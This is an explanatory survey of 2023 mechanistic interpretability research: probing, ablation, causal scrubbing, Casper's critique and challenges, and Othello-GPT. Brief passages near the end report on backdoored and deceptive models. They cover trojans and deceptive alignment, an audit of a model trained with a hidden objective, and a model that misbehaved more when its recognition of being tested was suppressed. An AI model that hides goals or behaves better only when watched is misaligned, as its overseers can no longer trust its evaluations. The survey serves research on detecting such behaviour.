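# Interpretability research on the AI Alignment Forum, January to June 2023

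## What does a reader need to know about the forum and the methods?

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's weights and internal values to work out the procedure by which it computes its outputs. Training sets the weights, and the network computes the internal values, called activations, anew for each input. Nobody writes the procedure down, so a trained network is like a program whose source code is missing. Neel Nanda, who has worked on the problem at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made that comparison on the podcast AXRP in February 2023.

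People who worry about advanced AI have another reason to want to reverse-engineer models. A model may pass every test because it does what its developers intended or because it has learned what testers like to see, and its outputs may look the same in both cases. In the first half of 2023, a good deal of work on this problem, and debate about whether that work was useful, appeared as posts on the AI Alignment Forum.

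### The forum

The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, launched the forum on 29 October 2018 as a hub for technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Every forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). LessWrong posts reach the forum when forum members promote those they think are good enough. Each site keeps its own karma for a post, a score based on readers' votes.

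The forum has a small membership. In its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), the LessWrong team estimated that 50 to 100 people could post without review. Everyone else could submit a post for approval, or publish on LessWrong and hope the forum would accept it. The team said it had built a website instead of a journal because publication is immediate, readers rate quality as they go, and anyone can link to the result.

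Not everybody thought this was enough. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) reported why researchers outside academia said they didn't write papers. Everyone they wanted to reach was already in the conversation, they didn't know how to write for machine-learning conferences, and they had no time to learn. Krueger, an academic, also suggested a more cynical explanation, that staying unpublished builds a moat around your research because newcomers have to come and talk to you. Commenters mostly rejected this explanation, since anyone can read a forum post for free. One defended not publishing at conferences, arguing that for some projects, getting a paper accepted would cut the amount of useful work done by half or more.

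Even authors who wanted to publish formally could be turned down. Nanda reported that arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers first appear, rejected his post on why small networks abruptly start to generalise, and then rejected a properly typeset version. The work eventually became a paper. Publishing norms have since changed. A later commenter under Krueger's post saw a significant shift towards papers over two years, and a group of researchers has announced *An Alignment Journal*, a philanthropically funded journal for the field.

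### MATS

Several of the 2023 projects came out of MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers. It was then called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, one of the two groups that ran it. The winter cohort's projects fall in these six months. The cohort's schedule in *SERI MATS Program* (2022) was part-time online training from 7 November to mid-December 2022, then full-time research in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023, with two-month extensions for some. Mentors set the first research direction and met their scholars for an hour or two a week. Nanda and Alex Turner were both mentors.

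MATS counts 58 fellows and 17 mentors in that cohort. The papers it lists include a study of a network that solves mazes, work by Turner and colleagues on steering language models, and a search by Wes Gurnee and colleagues for over 100 features in seven language models. Eight weeks is a short time for research, which probably helps explain why so much appeared first as posts. The summer 2023 cohort, for which MATS counts 60 fellows, began its main research phase only in July, so most of its results came later.

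### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and its successors. A transformer takes text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next.

Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The model first looks up a vector for each token (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small) in a table learned during training, then adds information about the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer takes the vector x at some position and outputs x + a + m, where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*,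 Nanda described drawing the stream as a big central channel, with each layer as a small detour off it.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each position has a query, a key (roughly a label for what the position holds) and a value (the content itself). When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the head copies the value from the earlier position to the later one. An MLP works on one position at a time.

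To predict "Paris", a head at "Tower" might first bring over the information that the previous word was "Eiffel". An MLP at the same position could then add a vector that represents being in Paris, and a head in a later layer could copy that vector to "in". After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get a high probability. In real models, though, nearly every component contributes at least a little to nearly every prediction, and some contribute far more than others.

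### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* includes the examples that the text is Python code and that a token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". Nanda admits that the notion is fuzzy. The linear representation hypothesis makes it more definite by claiming that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. The main argument for the hypothesis is that a transformer mostly multiplies and adds, and directions are the easiest thing to pick out with these operations.

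As a two-dimensional example, let the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stand for "this is in Paris". Projecting an activation onto d, by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, gives the feature's reading. If the activation at "Tower" is (2, 1), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the activation for a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate, in Berlin, is (2, −1), the reading is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A cut-off at 1 separates the two landmarks.

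Adding a multiple of d changes the feature. Adding 3d, or (1.8, 2.4), to the Brandenburg Gate's activation gives (3.8, 1.4) and raises the reading by 3, from 0.4 to 3.4. The reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 2.2, so whatever the network stores there does not change. Turner and colleagues used the same arithmetic, in 1,600 dimensions, to steer GPT-2-XL by activation addition.

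The researcher has to estimate d, and can do this with a linear probe. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and a linear probe uses only weighted sums of those activations. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the network, some about Paris and some not, records the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Those weights, read as a vector, are the estimate of d, which can be off if the two groups also differ in some other way. Nanda's work on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, depended on what a linear probe could recover.

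A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but language models appear to represent far more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings correctly finds only the first feature. When the first and second are both present, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a text might mention. Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular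 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition makes neurons harder to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the overlapping features.

A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out one identifiable task. The standard example uses two attention heads. If a text has already mentioned the Eiffel Tower and "Eiffel" appears again, the next word is probably "Tower". A head in an early layer copies the identity of each token to the token after it, so the first "Tower" is labelled "came after Eiffel". A later head, called the induction head, matches the new "Eiffel" to that label and raises the score of "Tower" as the next token. Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic found this circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs, and then found induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

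### Why probing is weaker evidence than intervening

A linear probe that is right 99 per cent of the time shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Nanda called probing "purely correlational" on The Inside View, and gave the extreme case of using GPT-3 as the probe on a very weak language model. GPT-3 would pick out the nouns and verbs regardless of what the weak model had worked out. Keeping the probe linear mostly removes that problem, since a weighted sum can compute very little by itself, but a linear probe can still find information that the rest of the network ignores.

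A probe can find a direction that the model does not use. The Brandenburg Gate's activation is (2, −1). Suppose that every later layer reads only along (0.8, −0.6). A probe along d, the Paris direction, still separates Paris from Berlin without error. But if a researcher adds 3d to the activation, the later layers still receive 2.2, so the model's prediction does not change. Probing alone would not have revealed that the later layers ignore d.

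If adding 3d does make the model place the Brandenburg Gate in Paris, then something downstream depends on the direction. An intervention is stronger evidence because the researcher changed one thing and the output changed with it. It is still not conclusive, because the altered reading of 3.4 is well above the 2.0 that the Eiffel Tower produced, and a network's response to values that ordinary text never produces can be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

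Ablation is an intervention in which a researcher removes part of a network's activations, for example by replacing them with zero or with values from another input, to see what changes. Curt Tigges and colleagues did this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, which MATS lists under its summer 2023 cohort. They found one direction that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and when they ablated it, a model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. Ablating the direction at the commas alone accounted for 36 of those 76 points, which suggests that the model had been storing summaries of the text's sentiment there.

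An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the last word of a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John then gives some milk to someone. Particular attention heads supply the name. But Nanda (2022) pointed out in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if you delete an important one of these heads, a later head takes over its job. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the deleted head had never mattered. Cody Rushing and Nanda found the same effect in several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, another paper from the summer 2023 MATS cohort. The repair was partial, and its size varied a lot between prompts.

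Causal scrubbing applies the idea to a complete hypothesis. It swaps every activation that the hypothesis says can be swapped, then measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. For example, a hypothesis might say that the prediction "Paris" depends only on a city feature at the word "Tower". The activations at "The" could then be replaced with those from any sentence, and the activations at "Tower" with those from any sentence about a Paris landmark, such as the Louvre. If the model still predicts "Paris" about as confidently as before, the hypothesis passes. If the prediction collapses, it depended on something that the hypothesis treated as irrelevant. A pass means little when the hypothesis permits very few swaps, because the test then changes almost nothing in the network.

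### The field at the start of 2023

On The Inside View, Nanda agreed with the interviewer that about five people were working on mechanistic interpretability when he started, and he put the number in 2023 at 30 to 50. Interest surged during 2022, when Anthropic published its work on induction heads in large models and a study of superposition in toy models, and another team traced the John-and-Mary circuit through GPT-2 Small.

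Nanda's list of 200 open problems, which he began posting on 28 December 2022, gave newcomers somewhere to start. He graded the problems by difficulty from A to D. A problems were for beginners and might take a few days to two weeks, B problems would take at least several weeks, C problems were substantial internship projects of two to three months, and D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed scoping. One problem was to reverse-engineer a single interpretable neuron in a one-layer language model, which to Nanda's knowledge nobody had done. Another was to find out whether other kinds of attention heads have backups.

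The list spread quickly. In January 2023 someone recommended it under the LessWrong question *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI alignment?*, though they said they hadn't looked at it closely. In March Jay Bailey turned it into a spreadsheet, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, so that people could sort the problems by difficulty and see who was working on each one. A Calvin University course page from that spring includes it among the introductory links. The following winter, 52 per cent of MATS scholars' presentations featured interpretability, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

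Despite this enthusiasm, Nanda had some doubt that the work was safe to publish. On AXRP he said that if he did net harm, his best guess was that it would be by helping people build more capable models. His example was S4, a new architecture whose designers had compared it with induction heads and might have been inspired by them.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list calling it fairly out of date, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders. Its nearest successor is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other places. They include Nanda and Stephen Casper of MIT, who in early 2023 was asking on the forum whether the field had produced anything an engineer could use.

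## Was interpretability research producing tools that engineers could use?

Stephen Casper thought that, on the whole, interpretability research was not producing tools that engineers could use. On 9 February, posting as scasper, he published *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), the first of twelve posts. In it he called the research "not very productive" and wrote that it might stay that way, though he admitted that he had phrased this as bait. One dataset listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but Casper saw few engineers using the results. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem, so he thought a field that hopes to align highly intelligent systems one day should already be producing tools that help with today's systems.

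Casper worked on interpretability himself, and on AXRP that May he said he felt good about it because people generally recognise it as important. But he objected to the standard researchers used to judge their own work. He told a parable about two researchers trying to understand and fix an image classifier with racial biases, to argue that a method deserves no extra credit for being difficult or interesting if an easy one works as well. Interpretability tools should therefore be judged against everything else an engineer might use to describe or debug a model.

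Saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, do badly by this standard. An engineer needs an input to use them, and can already see what the output is by running the model on that input.

Casper wanted researchers to judge tools by useful tasks, and he proposed three kinds. A good tool should help someone to:

- predict how a model will handle new and interesting inputs,
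- control what the model does by guiding edits to it, or
- discard the model and put a simpler, reverse-engineered program in its place.

### Casper's charges and the replies

Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability researchers in particular cherry-picked their results, studied toy tasks, relied on methods that would not scale, and had produced nothing useful.

Casper's best example of cherry-picking was the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small. According to the team that traced it, the model drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so by that explanation the model should output "Alice", but it correctly answers "Charlie". The circuit may well explain the model's behaviour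 on the sentences the team chose, but the model can evidently do more than the circuit explains.

Casper had a similar complaint about feature visualisation, which generates an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. He thought the images in a well-known 2017 article were much clearer than the technique's typical output. The article also included real images that excited the same neurons, as a check on its interpretations, and Casper asked why people shouldn't just use those. A commenter answered that generated images can reveal which aspect of a picture a neuron responds to when the real ones leave it unclear. Casper accepted that the two work well together, but he still wanted a test on a task.

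A deeper objection to toy tasks is that nobody needs a neural network for a task if a person can write a short program to do it. Casper concluded that practice on such tasks prepares researchers badly for the failures of advanced systems, because those failures won't come from such simple mechanisms. One commenter replied that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper did not dispute this in general, but he thought the hard part of real problems was guessing the program, which researchers can do in toy problems. He also saw no clear trend towards competitive tools in six years of work on circuits.

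He also doubted that the work would scale, because it relied on experts guessing by hand. He argued that automating that guesswork was the only kind of mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. A commenter thought this set the bar too high, and that people could go on contributing as long as the human labour grew much more slowly than the network. For example, if the labour grew with the logarithm of the network's size, each doubling of the network would add the same amount of work.

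To show how little mechanistic work had achieved, Casper listed results that researchers using other methods had already produced, such as rediscovering hidden triggers in a network and greatly reducing its errors in a high-stakes setting. He asked readers how impressed they would be if people studying circuits announced the same results.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on the first post with several reasons why useful tools might not exist yet. Researchers might have a clear plan that needed components nobody had built. They might only have a rough idea that this sort of work had to help eventually. Or they might be doing it because it was interesting or high-status. A clear plan wouldn't worry him, because people could check whether the research was on track. He thought the rough idea was very common, and he was somewhat worried that it led people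 to allocate their effort very poorly.

Casper asked for an example of a clear plan. Neel Nanda and a commenter called LawrenceC pointed to Anthropic's work on superposition. They saw superposition as an obstacle to understanding circuits in real language models. This is a fair answer to the demand for immediate results, but it also commits the field to predicting that better ways of separating overlapping features will eventually make interpretability more useful.

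Casper thought isolation from other researchers made all of this worse. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, he argued that safety researchers' work on superposition partly repeated an older literature on "disentanglement". One commenter strongly agreed, and added that causal scrubbing seemed closely related to research by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another was unconvinced, saying that groups often work on one topic under different names and that Casper needed a concrete example of someone claiming an existing idea as new.

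### What Casper wanted instead

Casper's proposals included combining existing tools, testing them on real systems and translating networks into programs automatically. He also recommended latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. In the latent version, they search for changes to the model's activations that have the same effect. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, developers may never guess the password, but they may be able to produce similar activations without it and train the model to behave well in that state.

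A model with a hidden trigger of this kind contains a trojan. Casper argued that finding trojans is technically very similar to finding deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during development and acts against its developers later. Trojans also suited the benchmarks he wanted, because whoever plants one knows which trigger the tools should find. He and colleagues put 12 trojans into image classifiers and measured how well various tools helped people identify the triggers. On multiple-choice questions with eight options, people using the best tool were right 49 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing.

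Casper set two puzzles for mechanistic researchers. For each, he made up a secret rule, trained a small network to follow it, and challenged readers to recover the rule from the network and explain how the network worked. The puzzles were still toy problems, but because Casper had chosen them, the people solving them couldn't pick convenient tasks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first and, with a reservation, the second. Each took them about 24 working hours, plus some days of further tests and writing.

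### The image puzzle

Casper's first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1, and got 95.58 per cent of the test images right. He supplied a picture of a handwritten "1" as a hint.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the 200-neuron layer just before the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Two directions captured about 90 per cent of the variation. When they plotted the images along those directions, the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.

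To find out what the arms meant, they generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron. Many of these images resembled a "1", and many others a "1" with black and white reversed. Casper's hint picture was at the far end of one arm. The furthest image on the other arm was a "0", which didn't help them, but the inverse of the hint picture matched that arm perfectly.

The rule they recovered scores a new image by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel of the hint picture, multiplying the result by the matching pixel of the new image, and adding up the products. Very high and very low scores mean class 1, and scores in between mean class 0.

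For example, if the hint picture is the four-pixel image (1, 1, 0, 0), the weights are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). An identical image scores 1 and its inverse, (0, 0, 1, 1), scores −1, so both belong to class 1. The image (1, 0, 1, 0) matches each of them in two pixels, so it scores 0 and belongs to class 0.

Casper's own rule used the distance between an image and the hint picture, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at small or large distances were class 1, and images at medium distances were class 0. If every pixel of the hint picture is exactly 0 or 1, this rule is equivalent to the rule based on the score, because the distance equals the number of 1s in the hint picture minus twice the score. In the example, the distances are 0, 4 and 2.

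The recovered rule matched the network's labels on 96.2 per cent of the real images. The network's labels differed from Casper's rule on more than 4 per cent of test images, so a simple rule was very unlikely to match them perfectly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ablated neurons to test whether the network works this way inside, since agreement on labels doesn't show that it does. They had identified 48 neurons that detect a "1", 31 that detect its inverse and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting the detectors to zero gave confusing results. The inverse detectors have a resting value below zero, so this raised their activity and pushed almost every image into class 1. They then set each neuron to the lowest value it took on any image instead. Ablating the inverse detectors this way reduced accuracy to chance on images that resembled the inverse and barely changed it on images that resembled a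 "1". Ablating the "1" detectors had the opposite effect.

Finally, they tested their hypothesis with causal scrubbing. They replaced the useless neurons' activations with those from random images, and each detector's activation with its activation on another image where, under their hypothesis, it should behave similarly. Between 93 and 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the replacement images for active detectors had scores within about 1 per cent of the original.

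In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, a retrospective from June 2023, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The explanation of the network was thorough, but the puzzle was less informative as a contest between methods. Casper regretted giving the hint picture because it had allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. By the standard of his own parable, though, an engineer who only needed the rule should have found it that way.

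### The transformer puzzle

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returned 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27 per cent of the others correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the attention heads hardly adapted to the input. When they froze each head's attention at its average pattern, the model gave the same answer for 92.9 per cent of pairs. Freezing attention makes the model much easier to analyse, because the residual stream after the attention layer is then the sum of a constant vector, a vector that depends only on the first number, and a vector that depends only on the second.

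Two directions in that space almost entirely determine the answer. Along each, the model adds a value for the first number to a value for the second and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The MLP does little more than combine the two checks with an AND, so the answer is 1 only if both totals pass. Suppose both thresholds are 1. A pair that contributes 0.7 and 0.5 along one direction passes there with a total of 1.2. If it contributes 0.2 and 0.3 along the other, it fails there with a total of 0.5, and the answer is 0.

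The whole description fits into four lists of 114 numbers. It reproduces 97.9 per cent of the answers of the model with frozen attention and 91.5 per cent of the full model's. The two researchers also tested it with causal scrubbing, and the full model kept about 94 per cent of its performance. They swapped the activations in every direction except the two important ones. Along those two, they swapped values on the same side of the threshold, and where one check failed they also swapped the other freely, because an AND with one failed check is 0 whatever the other check gives.

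None of this revealed Casper's rule, which was a short program. For a pair (x, y), it starts a score at 0 and takes these steps:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Raise x to the power 1.5, round down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
4. Add 5.5 if y is less than 133 − x and the score is below −3.

The label is 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise. For the pair (4, 100), step 1 adds 3 and step 3 adds −5, so the score is −2 and the label is 0. For (9, 100), step 3 adds −2, because 9 to the power 1.5 is 27, which leaves a remainder of 3. The score and the label are therefore both 1.

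Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could recover this program from the network because the network had never learned it. They thought it had memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps from neighbouring pairs. They didn't count this as a failure of interpretability, because interpretability is meant to find out what a model does, and knowing Casper's program wouldn't have helped them predict the model any better.

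Casper agreed up to a point and declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He still thought the result undermined some of the reasons for optimism about the field. If networks usually interpolate between examples, researchers who expect to find neat programs inside them are looking for the wrong thing. The result also made him doubt "microscope AI", the hope of learning about the world by studying what a model has learned, because researchers understood this model well and still didn't know the rule behind its data. The solution also didn't explain why the transformer learned the stripes produced by step 3 very well but made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between the two labels.

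Heimersheim and Hobbhahn seem right about what an explanation of a model should provide, and theirs provided it. Casper's conclusion about networks in general needs more evidence than one small transformer trained on an arbitrary rule, especially since his other network had learned a solution that was easy to explain. The asterisk led someone to try again, in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*.

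### From 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and others debated the same question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt opened by arguing that current work was very far from useful and failed to explain much of models' performance. He added that it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work.

Casper returned to his sequence in 2024 with addenda, one of which he labelled part 14 of 12. It sorts interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

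1. Pontification: researchers look at results and assert an interpretation.
2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Toy demonstrations: they do something useful, but in a small or hand-picked setting.
4. Useful engineering: they show that interpretability does a useful job better than other methods.
5. Net safety benefit: they show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps to build more capable AI.

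Casper thought researchers had just about reached tier 4. His best example was a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to expert players. Nobody had reached tier 5. Under the first post in 2023, Charlie Steiner had asked Casper how he planned for dual-use risks, and he had replied that he mostly had simple debugging in mind. Now he wondered whether he should have worried less about the field failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded.

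In May 2024 Casper also gave a probability for each of several things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. If he had thought something 80 per cent likely, the paper would gain 0.2 points for doing it and lose 0.8 for not doing it. The paper scored −0.74 in total, so it did less than he had forecast. He then made eight new forecasts about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with probabilities that summed to 165 per cent. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that if his team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result alone.

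A prediction market gave a 63 per cent chance that within a year someone would use sparse autoencoders, or something similar, to beat other methods on a practical task. Casper was still optimistic about this and thought the figure was too low. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reported that such methods had generally done no better than simpler ones at practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI is lying.

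Nanda moved closer to Casper's position. In December 2025 he and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and were turning to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first.

The field now also has a shared benchmark, which only partly answers Casper. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods on how well they locate circuits and variables inside language models. Its designers chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that they hadn't, which makes cherry-picking harder. But engineers do not yet need to find circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov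 and colleagues (2025) still describe measuring progress as challenging.

Audits of language models come closer to what Casper asked for. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The exercise shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

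Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, are better evidence. The company's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to show this, because the worry was that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. By 2026 such methods seem to have become a familiar part of releasing a model. Astral Codex Ten lists current interpretability techniques using a scheme derived from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the company's tests of that model.

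There is also commercial demand for interpretability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps them from using models that nobody can explain. Even so, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that reactions to the field still ranged from scepticism to dismissal, although success stories were multiplying.

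Some critics now worry that the field has gone too far in pursuing usefulness. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. It may answer that the other model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activations encodes that, which would mislead an auditor who relied on the answer about the very question the audit was meant to settle.

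## What could be read from a network's internal vectors?

Many researchers have studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, because they can check what they read from its activations. The moves of a game determine the board position, so researchers can compare their reading with the actual position.

### A board the model never saw

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

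Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and only 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

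They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, and small non-linear probes 1.7 per cent. The non-linear probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong on a network with random weights, so their accuracy on the trained network depended partly on what it had learned.

The researchers also gradually changed the model's activations until the non-linear probe classified one square as holding a different disc. The model then predicted the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

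So the model used a representation of the board, but apparently didn't store it as directions. This seemed to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah of Anthropic predicted that the representation was linear and that the probe was doing its own computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was non-linear.

### Mine and theirs

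Neel Nanda settled the question in about 20 hours over a weekend and posted the answer in March 2023 as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He writes that the clue was that some neurons fired on every other move. One of them fired on black's turns if D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns if the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. If the next square along the diagonal is empty, the player can move there and trap the disc on D1.

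The model predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. It can use the same neurons for black and white if it records each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of whoever moves next.

This is why a linear probe for colour fails. Suppose a black disc stays on F5 for two successive moves, and let m be the model's value for F5, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". When black is about to move, m is +1. On white's turn, one move later, m is −1, although the disc hasn't changed. For a white disc the signs are reversed, so colour can't be determined from m alone.

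It doesn't help to give the probe a second reading, t, which is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c, and the score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

| Disc on F5 | Player to move | m | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + b + c |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + b + c |
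| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − b + c |

The two scores for a black disc add up to 2c, and so do the two scores for a white disc. The first sum must be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. The colour depends on m multiplied by t, which a small non-linear probe can compute, and Nanda suspected that Li's probes had learned to do this.

When he trained a linear probe only on black's turns, it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped black and white in its answers.

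Linear colour probes got nearly 80 per cent of squares right, but that score is no evidence that the model keeps track of which discs have flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a predictor on simple facts about each game, including who placed a disc on each square and when, without having it work out flips. The predictor got 80 per cent of squares right, while Garg's linear colour probe got 74 per cent. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99 per cent, which is evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

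### Editing the board

Nanda also tested whether the model uses these directions. He took the residual stream after layer 4, measured its coordinate along the "mine or theirs" direction for one square, and reversed the sign, so a coordinate of 3 would become −3. He then ran the remaining layers and looked at which moves had become likely.

In the unedited games Nanda looked at, legal moves had log probabilities of around −2 (about 14 per cent) and illegal ones around −11 (about 1 in 60,000). After an edit, moves that were legal only on the edited board became much more likely, though usually not as likely as moves that had been legal all along. Nanda argued that even a rise from −11 to −4 (about 2 per cent) would be a major effect.

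He called this the weakest part of his investigation. It consisted of a few case studies, and he had to tune the multiplier on the reversed coordinate, using values between 0 and 16. One edit worked well only when he moved it to layer 3, and changing two squares at once was less reliable. He had also left the first and last few moves of each game out of the probe's training data because the model behaved oddly there, which made his task somewhat easier than Li's.

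A later paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), dealt with most of these problems. Its linear probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right. Andrew Lee, who ran all the paper's experiments, tested the edits on 1,000 positions. Adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with Li's more complicated method. But Lee made these edits to the residual stream at every layer, and editing too few layers didn't reliably change the model's predictions.

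Other studies support this result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the board layout.

The individual directions may still simplify how the model represents the board. A linear probe has 192 of them, one for each possible state of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) recovered them from a smaller set of parts: one vector for each square, one for each state and a rule for combining the two. The linear probe fits "F5 is mine" and "F6 is mine" separately, as if they were unrelated, although the model's representations of them share a structure.

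### How the model works out the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't follow the game move by move and flip discs as a person would.

In the summer of 2024, a MATS team supervised by Nanda found that the model uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the model towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The neuron activates regardless of whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also doesn't help with the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The team's best guess was that the model had learned a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside it.

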